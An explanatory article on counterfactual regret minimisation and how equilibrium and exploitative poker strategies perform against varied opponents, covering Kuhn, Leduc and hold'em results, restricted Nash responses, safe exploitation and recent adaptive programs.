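# How Equilibrium Strategies Perform Against Mixed, Non-Equilibrium Opponents in Multi-Player Games

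## Games with hidden information and how counterfactual regret minimisation works

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for computing strategies in games where players hide information from one another, usually illustrated with poker. A program plays a very large number of hands against copies of itself, records how much more it would have earned with other choices, and shifts its play towards those choices. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the algorithm for two-player poker, where the strategies it computes approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Later researchers ran the same algorithm on games with three or more players, where much less of the theory holds.

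Suppose a program trained in this way plays six-player poker with a fixed strategy against five strangers. One folds nearly every hand, another calls nearly every bet, two are decent amateurs and one is a professional. Is there reason to expect the program to hold its own? If it does, will it also profit from the two weakest players, or merely avoid losing to the strongest? MacQueen and Wright (2023) describe the general problem in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Self-play supplies as much training data as needed, but the agents a program meets afterwards may behave quite differently from the copies it trained with.

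### Trees, strategies and equilibria

Game theorists draw a game with several moves as a tree. Each node stands for a history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and each branch from it is an action available to the player whose turn it is. At some nodes, a random event such as a card deal determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a terminal history $z$, where player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i(z)$.

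A chess player always knows which node of the game tree the game has reached, but a poker player who holds a queen and faces a bet knows only that card and the betting so far. The opponent may hold any of the other cards. An *information set* contains all the histories that a player cannot tell apart when it must act, so the player has to act with the same probabilities at every one of them. The theory usually also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

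A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives player $i$ a probability for each available action at each of its information sets. A strategy profile $\sigma$ contains one strategy for each player, and $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of everyone except player $i$. The probability that play ends at $z$, written $\pi^{\sigma}(z)$, is a product to which chance and each player contribute one factor. Player $i$'s expected payoff is then

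$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{z}\pi^{\sigma}(z)\,u_i(z).$$

A *best response* to $\sigma_{-i}$ is a strategy that earns the most against those particular opponents. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Large computations only approximate this, and the *best-response gap* measures how far they miss:

$$\text{gap}(\sigma)=\max_i\Big[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big].$$

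The gap is the most that any one player could gain by switching strategies while everyone else's stay fixed. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and a profile whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The measure works for any number of players, but it considers only one of them switching at a time. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) brought CFR to three-player poker in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*. They averaged the gain over the three seats instead of taking the largest, so their $\varepsilon$ is a little more lenient than the formula above.

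A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, and constant-sum if they always add up to the same number. Subtracting that number from one player's payoffs turns a constant-sum game into a zero-sum one without changing anyone's incentives. By this definition, poker without a house fee is zero-sum with any number of players, but usage varies in the literature. *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing Agents* (Gibson, 2014) uses "zero-sum" only for two-player games and classifies three-player poker as "non-zero-sum". The strong theorems require both two players and a zero sum.

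Under those two conditions every Nash equilibrium gives player $i$ the same payoff, the value of the game $v_i$. This makes it possible to grade a single strategy by itself. Its *exploitability* is the distance by which its worst case falls short of the value:

$$e(\sigma_i)=v_i-\min_{\sigma_{-i}}u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

Averaging exploitability over the two seats cancels the game's value and leaves $\tfrac12\,[b_1(\sigma_2)+b_2(\sigma_1)]$, where $b_i$ is the payoff of player $i$'s best response, so we can measure how exploitable a pair of strategies is without knowing that value. With three players, the equilibria need not share a common value. The nearest analogue of exploitability would have all the opponents work together to hurt one player, even if that lowered their own payoffs, and Gibson thought this too unrealistic to be worth measuring in most cases. An exploitability figure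 for a game with more than two players therefore means little without an explanation of how it was calculated.

### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

CFR builds on a simpler procedure called regret matching. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches it with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two players stake a dollar each, and one throws rock against the other's paper. The player who threw rock loses, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have drawn, for 0, and scissors would have won, for +1. The regret for an action is the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff the player received, so the regrets are 0 − (−1) = 1 for paper, 1 − (−1) = 2 for scissors, and 0 for rock. Regret matching chooses the next throw with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, which are 1/3 for paper, 2/3 for scissors, and 0 for rock. The choice is random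 because a player who always chose the most regretted action would be predictable and easy to beat.

Regrets accumulate from round to round. Suppose the player now throws scissors and the opponent throws rock. This round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, bringing the totals to 1, 3 and 2. On the third throw, the player therefore chooses rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

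Over $T$ rounds, a player's average regret is

$$\bar R_i^T=\frac{1}{T}\max_{\sigma_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma^t)\big],$$

the amount per round by which the best single strategy, picked with hindsight and kept throughout, would have beaten what the player did. When the update uses expected payoffs in place of individual throws, regret matching keeps this quantity below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the spread between the best and worst payoffs and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The bound holds however the opponents play. In rock-paper-scissors the spread is 2 and there are three actions, so after a million rounds the average regret is at most about a third of a cent per round. Halving that takes four million rounds.

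### From a single throw to a hand of poker

A hand of poker involves so many decisions that regret matching cannot practically treat each complete plan for the hand as a single action. Even in three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with four cards, each player has 16 information sets with two actions at each, and therefore $2^{16}$ = 65,536 plans. CFR instead runs regret matching separately at each information set and keeps a regret total for each action there, which comes to 32 totals per player in this game.

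For that it needs a way to score one decision when the payoff also depends on everything before and after it. Zinkevich and colleagues found one in the *counterfactual value* of an information set $I$, which Gibson writes as

$$v_i(I,\sigma)=\sum_{z\in Z_I}\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])\;\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)\;u_i(z).$$

The sum is over the terminal histories that pass through $I$, and $z[I]$ is the point in $I$ on the path to $z$. The factor $\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])$ is the probability that chance and the opponents bring play to that point, and $\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)$ is the probability that play continues from there to $z$. Player $i$'s own probability of reaching $I$ is left out so that the calculation treats the player as having tried to reach $I$, hence the name "counterfactual". Regrets therefore still accumulate at full weight at points the current strategy rarely reaches.

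On each iteration, the regret for action $a$ is the counterfactual value that $I$ would have if the player always took $a$ there and changed nothing else, minus its value under the current mixture of actions.

CFR adds these regrets up over the iterations to a total $R_i^T(I,a)$ and applies regret matching to the totals:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R_i^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R_i^T(I,b),\,0)},$$

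with equal probabilities if no total is positive.

The original two-player Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Two players ante one chip each and receive one card each from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice, and a player who faces a bet either folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. CFR starts with every choice at fifty-fifty. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the first player has either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time with either card, so each history has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Folding loses the ante in both, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a value of 0. The fifty-fifty mixture is worth −1/12.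 Subtracting that from the value of each action gives a regret of +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so on the next iteration the player always calls in this situation.

That is far too often, since in equilibrium the queen calls one bet in three. But the first player's strategy has moved as well. Against an opponent who folded half the time, bluffing with the jack looked better than checking, so on the second iteration the jack always bets, and it runs into an opponent who now calls with both of the better cards. If both players update at the same time, the totals after that iteration favour checking by five to three, and the jack goes on to bluff with probability 3/8. (In equilibrium it bluffs at most a third of the time.)

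The strategies of single iterations may go on lurching about like this. What CFR returns is their average:

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

The average strategy weights each iteration by the probability that the player's own choices would have led to $I$ on that iteration. The proof of convergence to equilibrium applies to this average, and the final iteration's strategy may be far from equilibrium. According to Neller and Lanctot, people misunderstand this more often than anything else about the algorithm.

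### The convergence theorem for two players

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its separate information sets. Regret matching drives each of those towards zero, so the average regret for the whole game goes to zero too, at a rate of at worst

$$\bar R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T},$$

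where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. The step from low regret to equilibrium is an older result, and it applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall: if both players have average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, their average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

Let $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ be the two players' average payoffs during training. Low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than $\bar u_1+\varepsilon$ on average against the sequence of strategies that player 2 used. A fixed strategy has the same average payoff against that sequence as against player 2's average strategy $\bar\sigma_2$, so player 1's best-response payoff satisfies $b_1(\bar\sigma_2)\le\bar u_1+\varepsilon$. Likewise, $b_2(\bar\sigma_1)\le\bar u_2+\varepsilon$. Because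 the game is zero-sum, $\bar u_1+\bar u_2=0$, and adding the two inequalities gives $b_1(\bar\sigma_2)+b_2(\bar\sigma_1)\le 2\varepsilon$. The payoffs of the average strategies against each other also sum to zero, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy.

An exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. With three or more players, the regret bound still holds, but averaging each player's strategy separately may not produce an equilibrium, because two opponents' strategies may have been correlated during training and their separate averages lose that correlation. Low regret then yields only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution over play in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed strategy chosen in advance.

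In practice, CFR converges much faster than the bound guarantees. Two-player limit hold'em has just under $10^{18}$ game states, which Zinkevich and colleagues cut to about 1.65 × $10^{12}$ by treating similar hands as identical. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet (the fixed bet of the early rounds) per hand. This figure applies only to the simplified game.

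Each of those iterations took little computation because the program used sampling, which updates only part of the tree each time but needs more iterations. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved CFR+ sound and ran it on the full two-player limit game, reaching an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Neural variants replace part of the calculation with a learned estimate. For example, the poker program DeepStack combines CFR with a neural network that estimates values, according to the int8 blog's *Counterfactual Regret Minimization*.

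### Kuhn and Leduc poker with three players

Abou Risk and Szafron count about $10^{24}$ game states in three-player limit hold'em, and running CFR on even a crude simplification of it took them weeks. Calculating a best response for every seat was infeasible, so they extended two small two-player games to three players. Other researchers have since used these games.

Three-player *Kuhn poker* uses four cards, ranked from high to low as king, queen, jack and ten. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card, and the fourth card stays out of play. In the single round of betting, players may check or bet one chip until somebody bets. The others must then each fold or call, and nobody may raise. The remaining player with the highest card wins the pot. A player can face four betting situations with any of four cards, which gives the 16 information sets. Each contains six histories,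 one for every way of dealing two of the three unseen cards to the opponents.

The game is also useful for experiments because Gibson and others worked out a family of exact Nash equilibria for it, though Gibson left open whether any exist outside the family. This let Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, test exact equilibrium players in games with other kinds of agents. They rotated the seats after every hand, which kept position from favouring any agent. Under the strategies that Abou Risk and Szafron computed, the last player to act won about 0.096 antes per hand, while the first lost about 0.054.

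Three-player *Leduc poker*, also called Leduc hold'em, is closer to real poker. The deck has eight cards, two each of king, queen, jack and ten. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. The first betting round has bets of two chips. One shared card is then dealt face up, and the second round has bets of four chips. Each round allows one bet and one raise. A player whose private card pairs the shared card wins; if nobody has a pair, the highest card wins, and equal hands split the pot. Unlike Kuhn poker, the game has raises, split pots and hands whose strength changes halfway through. The advantage of acting last is also larger than in Kuhn poker, at about 0.44 antes per hand in Abou Risk and Szafron's calculation.

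Results for three-player Leduc come from different versions of the game. MacQueen and Wright kept the eight-card deck, whereas Gibson used six cards, without the tens, for both two and three players. With three private cards and one shared card in play, the six-card deck leaves two cards undealt instead of four, so a player can infer considerably more about what the others hold.

### Units of win rate

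Larger experiments mostly use Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards are revealed in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. Bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack. Two players make forced bets before the deal, called the small blind and the big blind, and the big blind is usually twice the small blind. Win rates are measured in big blinds. Researchers tend to use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand) and poker players use big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100); 10 mbb per hand equals 1 bb/100. Older papers use "millibets", which Zinkevich and colleagues define by the small bet and Abou Risk and Szafron by the big blind, but these two amounts are the same in limit hold'em.

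A player who folds every hand loses one small blind and one big blind each time the deal goes round the table, provided that the others do not fold first. That is 750 mbb per hand with two players, 500 with three and 250 with six. Differences between competent players are far smaller and take many hands to detect. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a player who is better by 10 millibets per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Kuhn and Leduc poker have no blinds, so their results are given in antes or chips per hand. The two units are equal when the ante is one chip.

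## What equilibrium play guarantees against one opponent, and what it gives up

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the game's value even against an opponent who has studied the strategy and prepared for it. To prove this, let $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium that pays player 1 the value $v_1$. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, so for every strategy $\sigma_2$

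$$u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\le u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)=-v_1.$$

The payoffs sum to zero, so changing the sign of both sides gives

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\ge v_1\quad\text{for every }\sigma_2.$$

The change of sign works only with two players, because with a third, player 1 can lose even when an opponent does not gain. With two players, player 1 also cannot guarantee itself more than $v_1$, because $\sigma_2^*$ guarantees player 2 at least $-v_1$. The value $v_1$ is therefore player 1's maxmin value, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Any equilibrium a player computes gives it the same guarantee. If two programs have found different equilibria, the first still gets at least $v_1$ and the second at least $-v_1$, and since their payoffs sum to zero, they get exactly those amounts.

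The guarantee applies to average payoffs, and the value of a seat may not be zero. In two-player Kuhn poker the first player's value is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so two equilibrium players break even only if they alternate seats. An approximate equilibrium strategy with exploitability $e$ guarantees an average payoff of at least $v_1-e$. The limit hold'em strategy of Tammelin and colleagues can therefore lose no more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand to any opponent, averaged over the two seats.

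### Mistakes that cost nothing against an equilibrium

Against a weak opponent the equilibrium player may earn more than $v_1$. Player 2's best response to $\sigma_1^*$ earns exactly $-v_1$, so

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)-v_1=b_2(\sigma_1^*)-u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2).$$

The right-hand side is the payoff player 2 loses by playing $\sigma_2$ instead of a best response to $\sigma_1^*$. The equilibrium player gains exactly that amount, no matter how badly $\sigma_2$ would do against another opponent.

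In two-player Kuhn poker, some large mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium player. That player bets with a king three times as often as it bluffs with a jack, so an opponent who calls with the queen runs into a king three times in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average of −1. Folding costs the one-chip ante, which is also −1. An opponent holding the queen therefore does equally well against this player by always calling or never calling. Calling one time in three, the equilibrium frequency, matters only because a different player could exploit any other frequency by bluffing more or less often.

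Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated what an equilibrium strategy and a best response each earn from several scripted Kuhn bots, in chips per hand:

| Scripted bot | Equilibrium earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds every hand | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls nearly every bet | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Always bets the queen, sometimes folds the king | 0.166 | 0.217 |
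| "Maniac": bluffs with every jack, calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |
| "Nit": bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

The maniac and the nit make opposite mistakes, and the equilibrium strategy wins nothing from either. It does well against the third bot, which folds a king to a bet, because that fold loses three chips no matter who made the bet.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An *EV mistake* (for expected value) is an action that equilibrium play never takes and that loses value against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is an action that belongs in the equilibrium mixture but that the player takes too often or too rarely. An equilibrium player profits only from an opponent's EV mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors has no EV mistakes, because every throw has an expected payoff of zero against an opponent who randomises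 evenly.

### Solving a smaller game than the one at the table

The guarantee holds in the game that the program solved, which for no-limit hold'em was long a much smaller game than the full one. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the two-player game has over $10^{160}$ decision points, so the leading programs of the 2010s used a simplified version called an *abstraction*. They grouped hands of similar strength and potential, allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or the whole stack, and ran a variant of CFR on the smaller game. During play, they translated each real situation into the nearest one in the abstraction. An equilibrium of the abstraction protects a player only against opponents confined to the same abstraction.

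Nobody knew how much this mattered until Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a cheap way to attack such programs. Calculating a true best response was out of the question, so they wrote a simple opponent called local best response. It has access to the bot's strategy and keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands the bot might hold, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each of the bot's actions. When its own turn comes, it looks one action ahead. It assumes that the bot will either fold at once or that both players will check and call until the end. If the pot is $P$, the amount needed to call is $c$ and the extra bet is $a$, it values the bet at

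$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\big],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the bot folds and $w$ is the probability of winning against the hands that do not fold. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if every value is negative.

Local best response is itself a legal strategy, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, though sometimes a loose one. For example, the best plan against a bot that always calls is to wait for the last card and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely to win than lose, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 because it bets everything as soon as it is ahead. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it call through the first two rounds.

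Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the University of Alberta's Hyperborean from 2013 and 2014, and Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. Each could be exploited for more than 3,180 mbb per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. An attacker restricted to folding and calling still won between 407 and 1,048 mbb per hand.

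Most of the bots' losses came from grouping the cards. An attacker limited to pot-sized and all-in bets still won most of the money, and the bots' own abstractions almost always included those bets. But distinguishing more hands leaves room for fewer bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tried a bot that distinguished every hand but included only four actions in its abstraction. A full best response limited to those four actions could win just 90 mbb per hand from it, while local best response won 2,403 using other bet sizes.

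The top three programs of 2016 had all finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other in their matches. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four programs in these tests, but Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Evidently a program can do well against its rivals and still be highly exploitable by an opponent unlike any of them.

Later programs refined their strategies during play. Libratus started from a precomputed blueprint, then solved the part of the game it had reached. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus beat professionals by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. This figure measures its winnings against those particular players and does not bound how much a different opponent could win from it.

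### The price of exploitation in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player must give up some safety to profit from an opponent's frequency mistakes. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Equilibrium play earns 0 against this opponent. Always throwing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round, but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

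One compromise is to throw paper with probability $e$ in each round and play the equilibrium otherwise. This gains $0.25e$ on average and loses at most $e$. Another is to move probability $e$ from scissors to paper, so that rock, paper and scissors have probabilities $(1/3,\ 1/3+e,\ 1/3-e)$. Against this opponent, paper averages 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so the shift gains $0.5e$. If the opponent switches to scissors, rock wins with probability 1/3 and paper loses with probability $1/3+e$, for an average of $-e$. If the opponent switches to paper, scissors wins with probability $1/3-e$ and rock loses with probability 1/3, so the average is also $-e$. The second compromise therefore gains twice as much as the first, with the same worst-case loss.

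The coin wastes risk because it takes probability from rock and scissors equally, although rock breaks even against this opponent and only scissors loses. No strategy improves on the second compromise. Write $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ for the probabilities of the three throws. The profit is $0.25(x_P-x_S)$, and

$$x_P-x_S=(x_P-x_R)+(x_R-x_S).$$

The first bracket is the player's loss against constant scissors, and the second is its loss against constant paper. If each loss is at most $e$, the profit is at most $0.5e$.

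At $e=1/3$ the player no longer throws scissors. It earns 1/6 per round, which is two-thirds of the maximum profit at one-third of the maximum risk. Any further shift has to take probability from rock, and the best profit then rises much more slowly, as $(1+e)/8$, until it reaches 0.25 at $e=1$.

### Restricted Nash response

In poker, nobody can find the efficient compromise by inspection. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling gave a general method for finding it in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They assume that the opponent follows a given model $\sigma_2^{\text{fix}}$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. A *restricted Nash response* is player 1's equilibrium strategy under this assumption.

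*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game that yields it. A chance event that only player 2 sees selects one of two copies of the original game. In one copy, which chance selects with probability $p$, player 2's moves follow the model automatically. In the other, player 2 chooses freely. Player 1 does not know which copy it is in. The result is still a two-player zero-sum game, so CFR can solve it, and player 1's strategy maximises

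$$p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^{\text{fix}})+(1-p)\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

No strategy with an equally good worst case can earn more against the model, because such a strategy would score higher on this formula. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 moves the solution from an equilibrium to a full best response, giving up as little as possible in the worst case for each gain against the model.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the method gives the same compromise found by hand. While $p$ is below 2/3, the free copy of the opponent can offset the model's surplus of rock by playing rock less often, so player 1 has no reason to leave the equilibrium. At $p=2/3$ the free copy never plays rock, and every strategy of the form $(1/3,\ 1/3+e,\ 1/3-e)$ becomes a solution. Between 2/3 and 8/9 the solution is $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$, and above 8/9 it is to play only paper.

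Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested restricted responses in two-player limit hold'em. They found that ordinary best-response counter-strategies won heavily against the programs they were built to beat but did badly against others. Restricted responses still exploited the intended opponent and were far more robust. Starting from equilibrium, a small sacrifice of safety gains a large share of the winnings available from exploitation.

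Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, report more recent measurements from two-player Leduc poker, using a variant that applies the probability $p$ at every information set separately. With an exact model of an opponent who called far too much, the response at $p=0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability. For $p$ up to 0.3, every response they computed was exploitable for less than 0.06 chips per hand.

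The most exploitable counter-strategy in that comparison, at 3.01 chips per hand, was the full best response to the least flawed opponent. Against a nearly perfect player, many actions have almost the same value, but a best response always plays the one with the highest value, however small the difference. The result is an extreme strategy that gains very little against that player.

Tossing a coin to choose between such a strategy and equilibrium play is as wasteful in Leduc as in rock-paper-scissors. Li and Huang compared this mixture with the restricted responses, using the same estimated models and $p=0.5$. The mixture earned only slightly more, but its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, compared with about 0.15 for the restricted responses.

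### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose on every hand if the model is wrong. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) whether a player could exploit an opponent over many rounds and still be certain of averaging at least the game's value. Their solution is to track how much the opponent's errors have given away and risk no more than what remains of it.

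The account starts at $k_1=0$. In round $t$ the player may use any strategy $\sigma_1^t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. After seeing the opponent's action $a_2^t$, it updates the account to

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_1(\sigma_1^t,a_2^t)-v_1.$$

The balance can never become negative, because the player never risks more than the current balance. Summing the updates over $T$ rounds shows that the expected payoffs total $Tv_1+k_{T+1}$, which is at least $Tv_1$. Each update uses the payoff averaged over the player's own random choices, so lucky wins don't increase the balance. If the player instead risked all its actual winnings, it would sometimes risk gains that came from luck, and the proof would fail.

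Ganzfried and Sandholm call the errors that add to the account *gifts*, and they proved that safe exploitation is possible only in games where the opponent can make them. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. The player must begin with equilibrium play, which earns zero against every throw, so the balance stays at zero and the player can never exploit the opponent with complete safety, even one who throws rock a thousand times in a row.

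Poker offers gifts, but hidden cards make some of them impossible to count. In Kuhn poker, an opponent who calls a bet with the jack turns a certain loss of one chip into a certain loss of two, and the showdown reveals the mistake. Folding the king is a larger error, but the folded card stays hidden, so a cautious player must assume it was a jack. Once a player has gained something from gifts, they can risk that gain to exploit frequency mistakes as well, but frequency mistakes can't supply the initial gain.

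### Programs that decide how far to deviate

Programs built in 2026 accept more risk than this, and some control it more firmly than others. Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted response, limits exploitability on each hand, to 0.15 chips in their main Leduc experiment. A player could in principle lose that amount on every hand indefinitely, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's account would not allow.

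The program starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations. For each action's frequency, it keeps a confidence interval that stays valid however often the program checks it. It treats a deviation as real only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation the interval permits. It calculates a restricted response to this cautious model and measures the exploitability of the complete strategy. If exploitability exceeds the limit, the program tries a lower $p$. A bad model can therefore reduce the program's profit without pushing exploitability over the limit.

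In the final fifth of an 800-hand session against each of 24 scripted Leduc opponents, the program earned 0.209 chips per hand above the game's value. Perfect knowledge of the opponents would have earned 1.169. A restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 earned 0.193 and happened to stay within the limit, so the elaborate schedule added little profit in this test, though it did add control over risk. Li and Huang also used an opponent that first posed as weak and then switched to a best response, which won 0.009 chips per hand from the program and 1.25 from a version without the limit.

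Much of the missing profit is due to a lack of evidence. It took around a thousand observations to distinguish a frequency of 28% from one of 10%, but 800 hands provided only tens of observations in each group. Of the 12 opponents with small errors spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

Two other programs learn to adapt by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read the opponent's past play. StratFormer, by Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, starts from a network that imitates equilibrium play in Leduc poker. In the first phase of training it keeps playing the equilibrium while it learns to predict the opponent's actions. Its inputs include running frequencies of folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. In the second phase it learns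 from a blend of equilibrium and best-response play. The weight on the equilibrium is

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=0.35\,\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the exploitability of the training opponent. Opponents above 0.40 therefore call for pure best-response play.

Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer on 12 new opponents, for 3,000 hands in each of three trials, and dealt the same cards to an equilibrium player for comparison. StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium player (they use that unit although Leduc has no blinds). But its gain against one hyper-aggressive opponent was 0.821, and without that opponent the average gain falls to about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the twelve. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against a moderate over-caller, which it probably tried to bluff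 too often.

Caen and colleagues created the opponents in this experiment by changing the equilibrium's probabilities only where it already mixes between actions. Such opponents make only frequency mistakes, so in theory an equilibrium player wins nothing from them. The equilibrium player's measured results ranged from −0.047 to +0.041 big blinds per hand, which is consistent with chance. The hyper-aggressive opponent was exploitable for 1.26 big blinds per hand, but the equilibrium player won 0.018 from it.

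AlphaExploitem, a program by Murgoci and colleagues, takes the raw record of earlier hands as input. One part of its transformer summarizes each completed hand, and another looks for patterns across the summaries. A separate network handles the current hand. The program trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider collection of older versions, and scripted bots. Murgoci and colleagues then measured its earnings against those scripted bots and against bots it had not trained against. They also tested it with the record of earlier hands hidden. The last column below averages their best-response figures for each group. All amounts are in chips per hand, a unit they use interchangeably with big blinds.

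| Game and bots | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem | Same, history hidden | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 1.92 |

Most of the profit above equilibrium disappears when the program has no access to earlier hands, so it comes from adapting to the current opponent. The equilibrium strategy does far better here than in the StratFormer experiment, and earns more than a quarter of the best-response profit in Leduc. These bots fold good hands and raise with bad ones at fixed rates, and many of those errors lose money against any opponent.

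Both groups checked safety by having their programs play an equilibrium opponent. StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium player on the same cards, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. These results are weak evidence of safety, because a player who always throws paper also breaks even against the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium but loses every round to an opponent who always throws scissors. Only a best-response calculation like Li and Huang's could show how much these programs could lose to a worst-case opponent.

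### Realised return against populations of opponents

Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a test that directly rewards exploitation in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023). An agent plays matches of 1,000 throws against each of 43 bots from past programming tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. The test measures the agent's average return over the population and the most that any one bot wins from it. An agent that throws at random with equal probabilities scores zero on both measures in expectation, because it breaks even on average against every bot, weak or strong. Several learning agents found profitable counter-strategies that carried over to other bots, but they still lost to the best bots.

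In no-limit hold'em, by contrast, weak players make costly errors all the time. The poker-training company GTO Wizard (GTO stands for "game-theory optimal") offers its program GTO Wizard AI as a standard opponent for other programs in the two-player game. The program approximates an equilibrium, computes its strategy during play and does not adapt to the opponent. It beat Slumbot, which had won the 2018 computer poker competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. By comparison, strong professionals win around 5 bb/100 from their usual opponents.

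Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against it. The models received a text description of the hand and had no calculators or other tools. The benchmark uses AIVAT to correct the results for luck, which replaces the effect of each random card or action with an estimate of its average effect. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues found that the correction reduced the variance of language models' results by a median factor of 54.

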